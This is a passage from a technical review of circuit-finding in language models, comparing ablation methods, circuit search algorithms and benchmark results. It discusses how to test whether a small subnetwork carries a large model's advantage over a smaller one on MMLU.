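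Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with an optimal constant, which contains no more information about the prompt than a random replacement does. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing. Li and Janson ablated single heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resample ablation. They also searched for circuits under each method. At 1,000 edges, the predictions of circuits found with optimal ablation diverged from the full model's by 62% less than with mean ablation and 88% less than with resample ablation.

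Optimal ablation doesn't work for per-question circuits. If there is only one question, the best constant for each component is the activation it already had, including any information about the answer. The method requires a shared circuit and many questions, and the experimenter has to test the constants on held-out questions.

*Causal scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) argues for resampling on the grounds that zero and mean ablation put the model in unnatural states for no principled reason, which can push performance in either direction. If a component's average value happens to raise a model's numerical estimates, mean ablation will help on examples where the model's estimate is too low and hurt where it is too high, even if the component is irrelevant to both.

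They also object that replacing a module's output with a constant removes variation the model may depend on. They imagine a model with three modules, trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The model normally uses the first two modules, but falls back on the third when the second is off. Setting the second module's output to zero triggers the fallback, so performance barely changes and the module looks irrelevant. Resample ablation instead gives the second module a wrong value, which doesn't trigger the fallback, so performance drops.

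The two papers disagree about whether damage from false information should count against a circuit. Chan and colleagues hold that if the complement doesn't matter, the circuit should work with any of the complement's normal values. Li and Janson point out that a circuit may contain everything needed for the answer even when a strong wrong signal overrides it. Measuring how much of the advantage a circuit carries seems closer to Li and Janson's concern, but Nanda asked for resample ablation, and a circuit that passes that test is a more convincing result.

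*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation and acknowledges that this is a weaker condition than drawing replacement activations from the full range of training text. In early experiments, the stricter condition was much harder to satisfy.

### Causal scrubbing

Resample ablation is a simple case of causal scrubbing, Chan and colleagues' method for testing explanations of what a network computes. Any such explanation implies that some changes to the network's activations should not affect its output. In Miller and colleagues' example, if a component detects whether the input is even, then replacing its activation on one even input with its activation on another should leave the answer unchanged. The experimenter makes random swaps throughout the model that should be harmless if the explanation is correct, and checks whether the model still performs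 as well.

Claiming only that a circuit has been found implies that the complement doesn't matter. This allows any swap of activations in the complement and none inside the circuit, which is resample ablation. A fuller explanation also allows swaps inside the circuit. For example, if a head only identifies the subject of the question, its activation on one chemistry question should work equally well on another. Nanda's experiment would not test claims like this. The full method also treats every path from input to output separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which Miller and colleagues say often makes the method intractable.

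In causal scrubbing, Chan and colleagues consider it reasonable to take all the replacements from one prompt or to use different prompts for different parts of the model, but these choices test slightly different hypotheses. In the chemistry example, using a single history question makes the complement push consistently towards one letter. If each component's replacement came from a different question, the pushes towards different letters would partly cancel out. Chan and colleagues advise against using a separate prompt for every component, however, because they want the model's internal signals to keep some of their usual correlations.

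They score an explanation by the percentage of loss recovered:

```
loss recovered = (randomised loss - scrubbed loss) / (randomised loss - original loss)
```

This has the same form as faithfulness. Randomised loss is the model's loss when each output is scored against the correct answer to a different, randomly chosen prompt. Resample-ablating the whole model gives the same loss on average, because each output then comes from another prompt.

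The randomised loss is higher than the loss from giving every option equal probability, because the model then puts high probability on a wrong option most of the time. For example, an invented model might always put 91% on one option and 3% on each of the other three, and be right on 75% of questions. Its loss is 0.95 and its randomised loss is 2.65. A circuit that gives every option 25% has a loss of 1.39, so it recovers 74% of the loss while carrying no information about the answer. Chan and colleagues say the percentage means little as a fraction and use it mainly to compare results. Gap share avoids this problem.

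A false explanation can also pass the test. In one of their examples, a model has to guess a bit that it cannot compute. It guesses when the stakes are low and says "I don't know" when they are high. A false hypothesis claims that the model answers correctly when the stakes are high. Under this hypothesis, the experimenter may replace a high-stakes round with a low-stakes one in which the model happened to guess the right bit. The altered model then scores better than the original because the replacement was chosen using the correct answer. The same would happen in a circuit test if the experimenter chose reference prompts that share the target's letter.

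### How much the method changes the score

Miller and colleagues list six choices that go into any ablation experiment. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six. Nanda's proposal settles only three of them:

| Choice | Options | Nanda's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the units | Heads and MLP layers, neurons, or other units | Open |
| What to replace | Whole components, edges, or full paths | Open |
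| Replacement value | Zero, noise, mean, or resample | Resample |
| Token positions | All, or only those outside the circuit | Open |
| Direction | Remove the signal from the target run, or restore it in a reference run | Remove |
| Which part | The circuit or the complement | The complement |

Miller and colleagues then re-tested three published circuits. The first is the GPT-2 small circuit for the John and Mary task. Its discoverers measured the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names, and reported that the circuit kept 87% of this gap. They had described the circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the figure rose to nearly 150%, meaning that the circuit's gap was larger than the full model's. Resample ablation gave lower percentages than mean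 ablation, and so did ablating at every token position. Some combinations of these choices gave negative percentages.

Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model barely preferred either name and the formula divides by that preference. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores than averaging first and then computing one percentage. Gap share would be even more unstable if computed question by question, because the large and small models do equally well on many questions, which puts the denominator close to zero, so it should always use averages over the whole test.

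The next circuit completes the documentation of Python functions in a four-layer model made only of attention heads. Its discoverers tested whole heads with resample ablation and found that the circuit was right on 58% of prompts, slightly more than the full model's 56%. When edges were ablated instead of whole heads, the circuit did much worse under resample ablation than under mean ablation. Miller and colleagues comment that its discoverers might have trusted the circuit more or less depending on which of these tests they had run.

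The last circuit is the most relevant to MMLU because it concerns factual knowledge. The task for Pythia 2.8B is to predict whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Under resample ablation, the circuit's accuracy was 0%, well below the 33% expected from guessing. The reference athlete always played a different sport, so the complement always pushed towards a wrong answer, and the circuit never overcame it. Ablating the whole model also gave 0% accuracy under resample ablation, but about 33% under mean ablation. The original research only sought to locate where the model recalls the sport, so this result doesn't refute it. But the result shows that a circuit can contain a place where recall happens and still fail Nanda's test completely.

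Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the ablation is specified. They show this with a tiny transformer whose parameters were written by a compiler, so its algorithm is known exactly. One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. The circuit must include this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but can omit it under resample ablation, which preserves it. Three search algorithms had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but they recovered it perfectly when the correct circuit was defined using the same ablation as the search.

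Newer models are also sensitive to the ablation method. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) finds circuits using activations from an altered prompt, then tests some of them with average activations instead. On the Python task, accuracy fell to 0.00 for circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Circuits that stayed accurate when the method changed generally kept most of the model's edges. This suggests that the problem gets worse as the ablated share grows, and a small circuit leaves almost the whole model to be ablated.

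*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that, with resample ablation, circuits in every model did slightly better on the kind of input they came from than on other kinds. The difference was no longer statistically significant with mean ablation, and it vanished with zero ablation. Circuit sizes and gap shares measured with different ablation methods are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and questions.

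### A wrong circuit or a disturbed model

Shlegeris and Nanda disagreed about whether to blame a failure on the circuit or the ablation. Resample ablation looks less likely to be at fault than zero ablation, because the component produced every inserted value on some input, although the combination of values can still be unnatural.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this with simple geometry. Suppose a model's normal activations fill a circle of radius 1. The rightmost and topmost points are both normal, but combining the horizontal coordinate of the first with the vertical coordinate of the second gives a point about 1.41 from the center, outside the circle. In the chemistry example, the residual stream likewise holds a mixture of electronegativity and treaties that ordinary text would rarely produce.

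Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways the model never uses on normal input. Such a pathway can produce the expected answer, so disturbing the model can make a circuit look better as well as worse. Li and Janson think it is hopeless to insist on natural combinations, because a neuron's value is almost fully determined by the other neurons in its layer and nearly any replacement breaks that relationship. They focus instead on whether the replacement gives later layers misleading information.

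Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tried to find out how often interventions succeed through hidden pathways. They planted such pathways in four models so that they would know when an intervention had worked through one. Measuring how far an altered activation lay from its nearest normal neighbor didn't help detect these cases, and it did worse than chance on a pronoun task. Testing what happened in later layers worked much better, but it wasn't reliable when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

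When Liu and Chen applied this test to unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on abnormal activity in individual neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task for one type of intervention, which they had trained to succeed without using the direction that normally carries the information. These results are only mildly reassuring for circuit research, because Liu and Chen altered the model at one place at a time, while a circuit test replaces nearly everything. Searching a huge number of masks for one that succeeds could also favor circuits that rely on the disturbed state, much as training favored interventions that did.

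Self-repair further complicates isolating the circuit. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer during factual recall, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which had no obvious reason to learn to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024) resample-ablated single attention heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* and found partial self-repair across model sizes and families.

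Some self-repair happens without any backup. In the John and Mary task, certain heads copy the right name to the output, and others partly suppress whatever name has been copied. Removing the copying heads leaves less to suppress, so the net loss is smaller than expected. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to two of these suppressing heads.

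Self-repair makes it hard to find components by removing them one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how well single ablations identify the backup heads in GPT-2 small, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Single ablations scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement value. Looking for heads that become important after others have been ablated raised the score to between 0.94 and 0.97.

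In Nanda's test, the complement cannot repair anything because its outputs are fixed in advance. The circuit's own components still respond to the changed signals, and some may perform functions they don't perform in the intact model. The complement also cannot counteract the circuit in the usual way. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the most likely token, so if the mask ablates them, the circuit may become more confident than the full model. This might partly explain why the John and Mary circuit reached nearly 150%.

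Testing the same circuit with both resample and optimal ablation on held-out questions can help narrow down why it fails. If it fails even with constants tuned to do the least damage, false information from the complement is an unlikely cause, and the circuit probably lacks something the model needs. If it passes only with the tuned constants, the resample result may have understated what the circuit carries, or the constants may have activated a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Li and Janson acknowledge the second possibility but doubt that models keep many dormant mechanisms for complex tasks, because the redundancy would waste capacity. The evidence of self-repair weakens that argument.

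## Searching for the circuit and counting its size

Resample ablation can test any mask, but there are too many masks to test them all. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 attention heads and 36 MLP layers, and the number of ways to keep some of these and ablate the rest has 358 digits. Researchers therefore search by cutting connections one at a time, estimating each connection's effect, or training the mask by gradient descent. They first have to decide what each mask entry represents.

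### The units in the mask

Most circuit researchers treat each head and each MLP layer as one unit, which is convenient, but the units differ greatly in size. In Qwen3-8B, an MLP layer has about 151 million parameters and a head about 1.3 million. A mask that kept every MLP layer and ablated every head would keep 3% of the components but two-thirds of the parameters. If the model stores its facts mostly in its MLP layers, as Nanda suspected, this circuit would contain most of its factual knowledge.

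Masks over edges are finer than masks over whole components. Researchers often give each attention head separate inputs for determining which tokens it attends to and what it copies from them, so that a mask can keep one input and cut the other. But each edge still carries a component's whole output, so an edge mask can limit which later components receive the facts stored in an MLP layer but can't remove any of those facts from the layer.

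When the units are neurons, a mask can keep some neurons in an MLP layer and remove others. Qwen3-8B has 12,288 neurons in each layer and about 442,000 in total. These form roughly 100 billion possible pairs, so it is more practical to choose the neurons first and then look at their connections.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, prefer the features of a sparse autoencoder, which tend to respond to one concept each. Features have a serious drawback for a gap experiment, because replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's version of them makes the model worse. With Gao and colleagues' autoencoder, GPT-4 performed only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute, even with no features ablated. An experimenter can add back the error, which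 is the difference between the real activations and the autoencoder's version, but the circuit then includes a part that nobody has identified, and the large model's advantage may well be in that part.

Individual weights are the finest unit. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) describes DiscoGP, which trains masks over weights and edges together. Its objective favors a small subnetwork that reproduces the model's behavior and whose removal leaves a network that performs badly. Counting weights allows a direct comparison between the size of a circuit and that of a small model, but a mask with billions of entries can easily overfit the questions used in the search.

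### Cutting one edge at a time

ACDC, short for automated circuit discovery, is the best-known greedy method. Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It works as follows:

1. Choose the units, the task and a threshold.
2. Start at the model's output and work back towards the input.
3. At each component, replace the signal on one incoming edge with its value from a reference prompt, and measure how much the model's output changes.
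4. If the change is below the threshold, cut the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Repeat until every remaining edge has had its turn.

According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), researchers most often measure the change as KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical.

The method is easy to understand but slow, because it runs the model at least once for every edge on every prompt. For the 386,713 edges of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 200 prompts, that would be about 77 million runs.

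The order of removal also affects the result. If either of two heads can supply a signal, ACDC cuts whichever it tries first, because the other still supplies the signal, and then has to keep the other. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) lists the order in which ACDC visits a component's inputs as an important setting. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task of copying from earlier in the text. Repeated runs under the same conditions chose different edges, but the resulting circuits worked about equally well, so any of them would do for measuring gap share. The paper suggests keeping the edges that most runs select.

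### Estimating all the effects at once

Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed, replaces these separate experiments with calculus. The experimenter runs the model on the target question and on a reference prompt, then makes one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients. A gradient says how much the score would change for a very small change in a signal. Multiplying it by the actual size of the change gives a first-order estimate of each edge's effect:

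```
effect of replacing edge u -> v  ≈  (r_u - a_u) · g_v

a_u = output of u on the target question
r_u = output of u on the reference prompt
g_v = gradient of the score with respect to the input of v
```

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The score is usually the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one. The experimenter averages the estimates over many prompts, ranks the edges, and keeps the top-ranked edges, up to the circuit's size limit. This method is called edge attribution patching, or EAP. According to *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025), it needs two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of edges.

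The estimate is exact if the score changes linearly with the signal, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose a component outputs 4 on the target question and 0 on the reference prompt, and the score equals this output up to a maximum of 1. Inserting the reference value would lower the score from 1 to 0. But the score is flat around an output of 4, so the gradient is zero and attribution patching estimates no effect.

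EAP-IG (the IG stands for integrated gradients) reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the reference prompt and the target:

```
effect of replacing edge u -> v  ≈  (r_u - a_u) · (average of g_v over Z points)
```

With five evenly spaced points, the component in the example outputs 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2. The estimated effect is −4 × 0.2 = −0.8, close to the true −1. One version, EAP-IG-inputs, blends the embeddings of the two prompts and needs about five times as many passes as plain attribution patching. EAP-IG-activations blends the activations layer by layer, which multiplies the number of passes again by the number of layers. Both versions still take little compute. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports that a search over whole components with EAP-IG on 256 examples took from 86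 seconds for GPT-2 small to about six minutes for Phi-2, a model with nearly 3 billion parameters.

A better estimate of each edge's separate effect still leaves out interactions. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured effects exactly, by patching, in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task. The main heads, which normally perform the task, scored 0.14 and the backup heads scored 0.74, because of self-repair, in which later components compensate for a patched head. When the researchers prevented this by also holding various later components at their normal values, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. A circuit built from the first ranking could therefore leave out the heads that matter most.

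### Training the mask

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, adjust all the edges together. They freeze the model's parameters and give each edge a mask value between 0 and 1, which mixes the live signal with the reference signal:

```
input to v  =  sum over u of  [ m_uv × live output of u
                                + (1 - m_uv) × reference output of u ]

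loss  =  KL(full model || circuit)  +  λ1 (t - s)  +  λ2 (t - s)²

s = share of edges cut so far        t = target share
```

Gradient descent changes the mask values to lower the loss. The first term keeps the circuit's predictions close to the full model's, and the other two push the mask towards the target size. Training also adjusts the strengths λ1 and λ2 to keep the mask moving towards the target, which rises gradually from zero. A second set of masks can switch off all of a component's outgoing edges at once. At the end, every edge's value becomes 0 or 1.

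Runs usually settle somewhat below the target sparsity, so Bhaskar and colleagues often set the target above 1, which no mask can reach. Because the target doesn't give the circuit's actual size, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports the number of edges that remain after rounding. Any gap experiment should use that number.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, with about 3.4% of the edges kept and a single H100 graphics processor:

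| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Time | KL, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run | |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Only Edge Pruning did better than choosing at random between the two names, which would give a KL divergence of 0.69. The comparison used 30 sentence templates. On a single template the methods were much closer, which suggests that the methods that need less compute do worse as the prompts become more varied. MMLU questions are far more varied than these templates. The comparison did not include EAP-IG.

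They then applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". With written instructions in the prompt, the full model was right 82% of the time, and a circuit with 1,041 of its 3,872,820 edges was right 79.25% of the time. With three solved examples instead of instructions, the full model scored 89.25% and a circuit of 1,464 edges scored 87.25%. The two circuits kept 91% and 95% of the full model's gain over the 50% expected from guessing, each with less than 0.04% of its edges. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs.

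This shows that a tiny fraction of the edges in a fairly large model can be enough for a task. But logic puzzles need no factual knowledge, and the reference prompt in this method differs only slightly from the target, so the edges outside the circuit still supplied much of the information needed. The experiment also didn't include a small model, so it couldn't measure the large model's advantage over one.

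Li and Janson's mask method, uniform gradient sampling, learns a probability of keeping each edge. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) uses this method with optimal ablation and trains the replacement constants along with the masks.

All these methods look for whatever the large model needs to do the task, including abilities that the small model shares, so none of them searches directly for the large model's advantage. An experimenter can run the search on subjects where the large model is well ahead, but the circuit must still include the parts that read the question and produce an answer letter.

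### Rankings on the MIB benchmark

The circuit track of *MIB* compares search methods on four tasks: John and Mary sentences, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the color of an object named in the prompt, and ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a challenging half. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. ARC is the closest of these tasks to MMLU.

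Each method has to supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. The benchmark plots their faithfulness against their size, using differences between logits rather than accuracy, and computes two areas. CPR is the area under the curve, so it rewards circuits that outperform the full model. CMD is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, so it penalizes departures in either direction, and 0 is a perfect score. These are CMD scores for Llama-3.1 8B, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* collects them:

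| Method | John and Mary | Arithmetic | Colors | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

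RelP is a newer attribution method that treats the model as locally linear when it computes gradients. *MIB* ranks EAP-IG-inputs first across all models and tasks, but plain EAP and RelP have slightly better averages on this model. Circuits built from whole components do badly, at least partly because *MIB* counts all of a component's outgoing edges when a circuit includes that component. Testing each edge exactly was feasible only for the two smallest models, and uniform gradient sampling needed too much memory for the larger models.

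The methods are nearly perfect on the tasks that researchers have studied for years and clearly worse on the science questions in ARC. Even the ARC scores probably overstate how well the circuits perform. Some of the benchmark's reference prompts for ARC repeat the same question with the options reordered or relettered, so the complement can supply the relevant fact.

In a shared task later in 2025, three teams submitted eight new methods for this track. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports no clear winner. One team resampled the training data and dropped edges whose estimated effect kept changing sign, which helped it get very good CMD scores, such as 0.01 for Qwen-2.5 on the John and Mary task. But it got 0.45 for Llama on the color questions, where plain EAP got 0.09. Another team averaged several attribution methods with Edge Pruning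 and did best on CPR. The published tables have no team scores for Llama on either half of ARC, and the organizers did not compare how much computation the methods used.

### About 100 neurons for subject-verb agreement

The benchmark mostly concerns edges between whole heads and MLP layers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* looks inside the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The task is to choose the right verb form after phrases like "The athlete that the managers like", which takes "does" rather than "do". About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice. A circuit of about 200 had nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing it did nearly the maximum damage. The researchers chose the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, and tested them on 40 others.

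Two changes in method made the circuits this small. An MLP layer in this model expands a vector of 4,096 numbers to 14,336 neurons, then combines their outputs into 4,096 numbers again. Earlier comparisons used those final numbers as the units, although each mixes contributions from all the neurons. Using the neurons instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second change, replacing integrated gradients with RelP, accounted for the rest of the improvement and also reduced the number of backward passes from ten to one. Circuits made of neurons were then about as small as circuits made of autoencoder features, without the autoencoder's errors.

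Researchers had widely assumed that neurons were too muddled to form small circuits, so this result is encouraging for the idea that a large model's advantage might come from a small part of it. However, the test ablated only MLP neurons outside the circuit and left the attention heads running normally. The connections were also less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the best method needed about a tenth of the candidate edges to pass 80% faithfulness.

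Small models also do well at subject-verb agreement. The paper has one example closer to factual knowledge, in which the chat version of the same model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found 257 neurons with a high estimated effect and picked out 23 whose descriptions made sense. Changing the activity of groups of these neurons changed the answer in mostly predictable ways, for example to the capital of another state. This shows that the neurons influence the answer, but not that they could produce it with everything else ablated.

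### Newer methods and larger models

Several methods from 2026 reduce the computation needed for searching. JuntaLearner, from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, gives every candidate a score, repeatedly draws random sets that favor high scorers, and replaces each set as a whole. It then adjusts the scores based on the effect on the output, using smaller sets as training continues. Each step tests a fixed number of sets, so the computation doesn't grow with the number of candidates, and testing whole sets reveals backup heads that tests of single heads miss. On five tasks, JuntaLearner did better than EAP-IG at finding heads whose removal damages performance. Nanda's test instead measures what the circuit can do alone, though JuntaLearner can also search by that criterion. The experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters and searched only attention heads, so they don't cover any facts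 stored in MLP layers.

Yin and colleagues' CircuitLasso needs no backward passes. It records activations on many prompts and predicts each unit's activity from earlier units by linear regression, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. In small networks with known circuits, it recovered the connections about as accurately as EAP-IG and much faster. It can also handle autoencoder features, for which a mask would need an entry for every pair of features. The largest model in the paper has 9 billion parameters. But regression finds units that vary together, whether or not one causes the other. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks the guarantee of faithfulness that comes from training a mask to be faithful.

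*MechRL* (2026) trains an agent by trial and error to remove edges. A single agent found circuits for the twelve behaviors it was trained on and for new ones without a fresh search. If this also works for varied knowledge questions, finding a circuit for each question could take much less compute.

JuntaLearner and CircuitLasso reduce the computation needed for the search, but neither has been applied to a model larger than the 13-billion-parameter one in the earlier Edge Pruning experiment. That scale is enough for the Qwen3 pair. One of the shared-task teams ranked the edges with EAP-IG and used the ranking as the starting point for Edge Pruning. This would also be sensible for the Qwen3 pair, because EAP-IG is fast and Edge Pruning accounts for interactions between edges.

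### Plotting gap share against size

Plotting gap share against size for circuits of many sizes shows how concentrated the advantage is, while one circuit's score gives little information about this. An attribution ranking makes the plot easy to produce because the experimenter can cut the ranking off at any point. Edge Pruning needs a separate run for each size, and ACDC needs one for each threshold.

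This invented curve uses the real MMLU scores of Qwen3-1.7B (62.63) and Qwen3-8B (76.89), and assumes that the fully ablated model guesses:

| Edges kept | Circuit's accuracy | Faithfulness | Gap share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 0% | −264% |
| 0.1% | 27% | 4% | −250% |
| 1% | 45% | 39% | −124% |
| 5% | 63% | 73% | 3% |
| 10% | 70% | 87% | 52% |
| 20% | 74% | 94% | 80% |
| 50% | 76% | 98% | 94% |
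| 100% | 76.89% | 100% | 100% |

The curve starts far below zero because a model that guesses is much worse than the small model. It crosses zero with about 5% of the edges and reaches Nanda's 80% with about 20% of them. For the Gemma 3 pair, whose small model is barely better than guessing, the curve would start at −4%.

If CMD were computed from accuracy instead of logit differences, these circuits would score 0.06, better than any method in the table above on ARC with Llama. Yet the 1% circuit is much worse than the small model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that such a summary can look so good because CMD and CPR give the step from 50% to 51% of the model as much weight as the step from 1% to 2%, even though almost any ranking works by 50%. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 1% and everything from 2% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.015. They prefer a logarithmic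 size axis, which gives more weight to small circuits. The sizes at which the curve crosses 0% and 80% are the most useful numbers for judging how small a sufficient circuit can be.

The plot should also include random circuits of the same sizes. If a random 20% of the edges did nearly as well, the search would have found nothing special.

### What "small" should mean

A small percentage of a very large model is still many parameters. Five percent of a 70-billion-parameter model is 3.5 billion parameters, so if the small model in the pair has 3 billion, the circuit is larger than the whole model it is supposed to outperform.

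Edge counts can mislead even more. The 40 MLP layers of CodeLlama-13B have about 8.5 billion parameters, or 65% of the model, and about 40 edges are enough to link them in a chain. A circuit with 1,041 edges, 0.03% of the total, could therefore run through most of the model's parameters. *MIB* uses a weighted count that puts circuits made of components, neurons and edges on one scale, but it gives a head and an MLP layer in the same part of the model about the same weight, though the MLP layer has about a hundred times as many parameters.

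Each way of counting supports a different claim:

| What is counted | Claim a low count supports | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | The advantage passes through few places | How much each MLP layer stores |
| Edges | Few connections matter | The size of the components they connect |
| Neurons | Few units inside the MLP layers matter | Attention heads that were never ablated |
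| Autoencoder features | Few learned concepts matter | Whatever the autoencoder failed to capture |
| Parameters | The circuit is small compared with another model | Whether it is simple enough to understand |

An experimenter who claims that a small part of the large model carries its advantage over the small one should report that part's size in parameters as well as in the unit the search used. The simplest rule is to count all the parameters of every component that still receives and passes on a live signal, and to list the embeddings separately. This gives an upper limit, since the answers may depend on only part of a layer. By this rule, the subject-verb circuit in Llama 3.1 8B includes much more than its 200 neurons. The neurons have about 2.5 million parameters, but the attention heads and embeddings that kept running have about 2.4 billion, or 30% of the model.

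For the Qwen3 pair, a circuit smaller than the small model would have at most 1.7 billion parameters, or 21% of the large model, but keeping every MLP layer whole takes 5.4 billion. A more generous comparison is with an ordinary model that has the same score. Interpolating between the Qwen3 models gave a size of about 4.8 billion parameters for an ordinary model with a gap share of 80%. A circuit that needs 5.4 billion to reach that share is therefore no more compact than an ordinary model. If a circuit needed only 500 million, that would be strong evidence that the advantage is concentrated.

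## Checking that the circuit carries the gap

A circuit can be small, hold up under resample ablation and reach a gap share of 80% for reasons that have little to do with the large model's advantage. The main danger is that the search creates the circuit's performance rather than finding the part of the model that was already responsible for it.

### Choosing a mask is a form of training

Training adjusts a network's parameters until its outputs match the right answers. A mask search leaves the parameters alone but adjusts thousands of switches for the same purpose. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has 386,713 edges. There are so many possible circuits with 5,000 of them that picking one out takes about 38,500 bits, or yes-or-no choices:

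```
log2 (ways to choose 5,000 edges from 386,713)       ≈ 38,500 bits
answers to 1,000 four-option questions = 1,000 × 2   =  2,000 bits
```

The mask could hold about 19 times the information needed to store every answer, and even a circuit of 160 edges would have enough capacity to do so.

This is an upper limit, because many masks give the same answers, most give nonsense, and no search can try more than a tiny fraction of them. But even a limited choice of masks can produce a misleading result. If a million masks each guessed at random on 100 questions, the best would get about 47 right. For the Gemma 3 pair, whose MMLU scores are 26.26 and 59.51, luck alone would then give a gap share of 62%.

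Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a number of questions that guarantees 95% confidence that a circuit's true accuracy is at most 5 points below its measured accuracy:

```
questions = (ln(number of masks the search could choose) + ln 20) / (2 × 0.05²)

one mask, fixed before the test      about 600
any mask that keeps 5,000 edges      about 5.3 million
```

The larger figure is a worst case, and real searches need far fewer questions. But MMLU has fewer than 16,000 questions, so the ones used in the search can't provide this guarantee. The risk also depends on the search method. An attribution ranking scores every edge with the same formula, which leaves only a cutoff to choose. Edge Pruning tunes every mask value to fit the search questions, so its circuits probably need more checking.

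Experiments with image networks show how much a mask can do by itself. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) describes networks with random, untrained weights that were changed only by switching some weights off. One such network reached 80% on test images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits where guessing gives 10%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten categories, the accuracy was 24%. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports that Zhou and colleagues got 65.4% on CIFAR-10 by training the probability of keeping each weight. It also describes a mask that made a random Wide ResNet-50 as accurate as a trained ResNet-34, a smaller network, on a large collection of photographs.

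These masks covered individual weights, so the search could keep or remove many more components than if it had masked edges between heads and MLP layers. The results show that a mask can encode a skill, but not how often this happens when someone prunes the edges of a trained language model.

### Held-out questions and an untrained model

The basic safeguard is to test the circuit on held-out questions, whose answers the search cannot have fitted. The experimenter also has to choose the circuit's size and the length of the search without using those questions, because trying 30 sizes and reporting the best held-out score makes them part of the search. It is safer to make these choices on a separate set of questions and use the held-out set for a single measurement.

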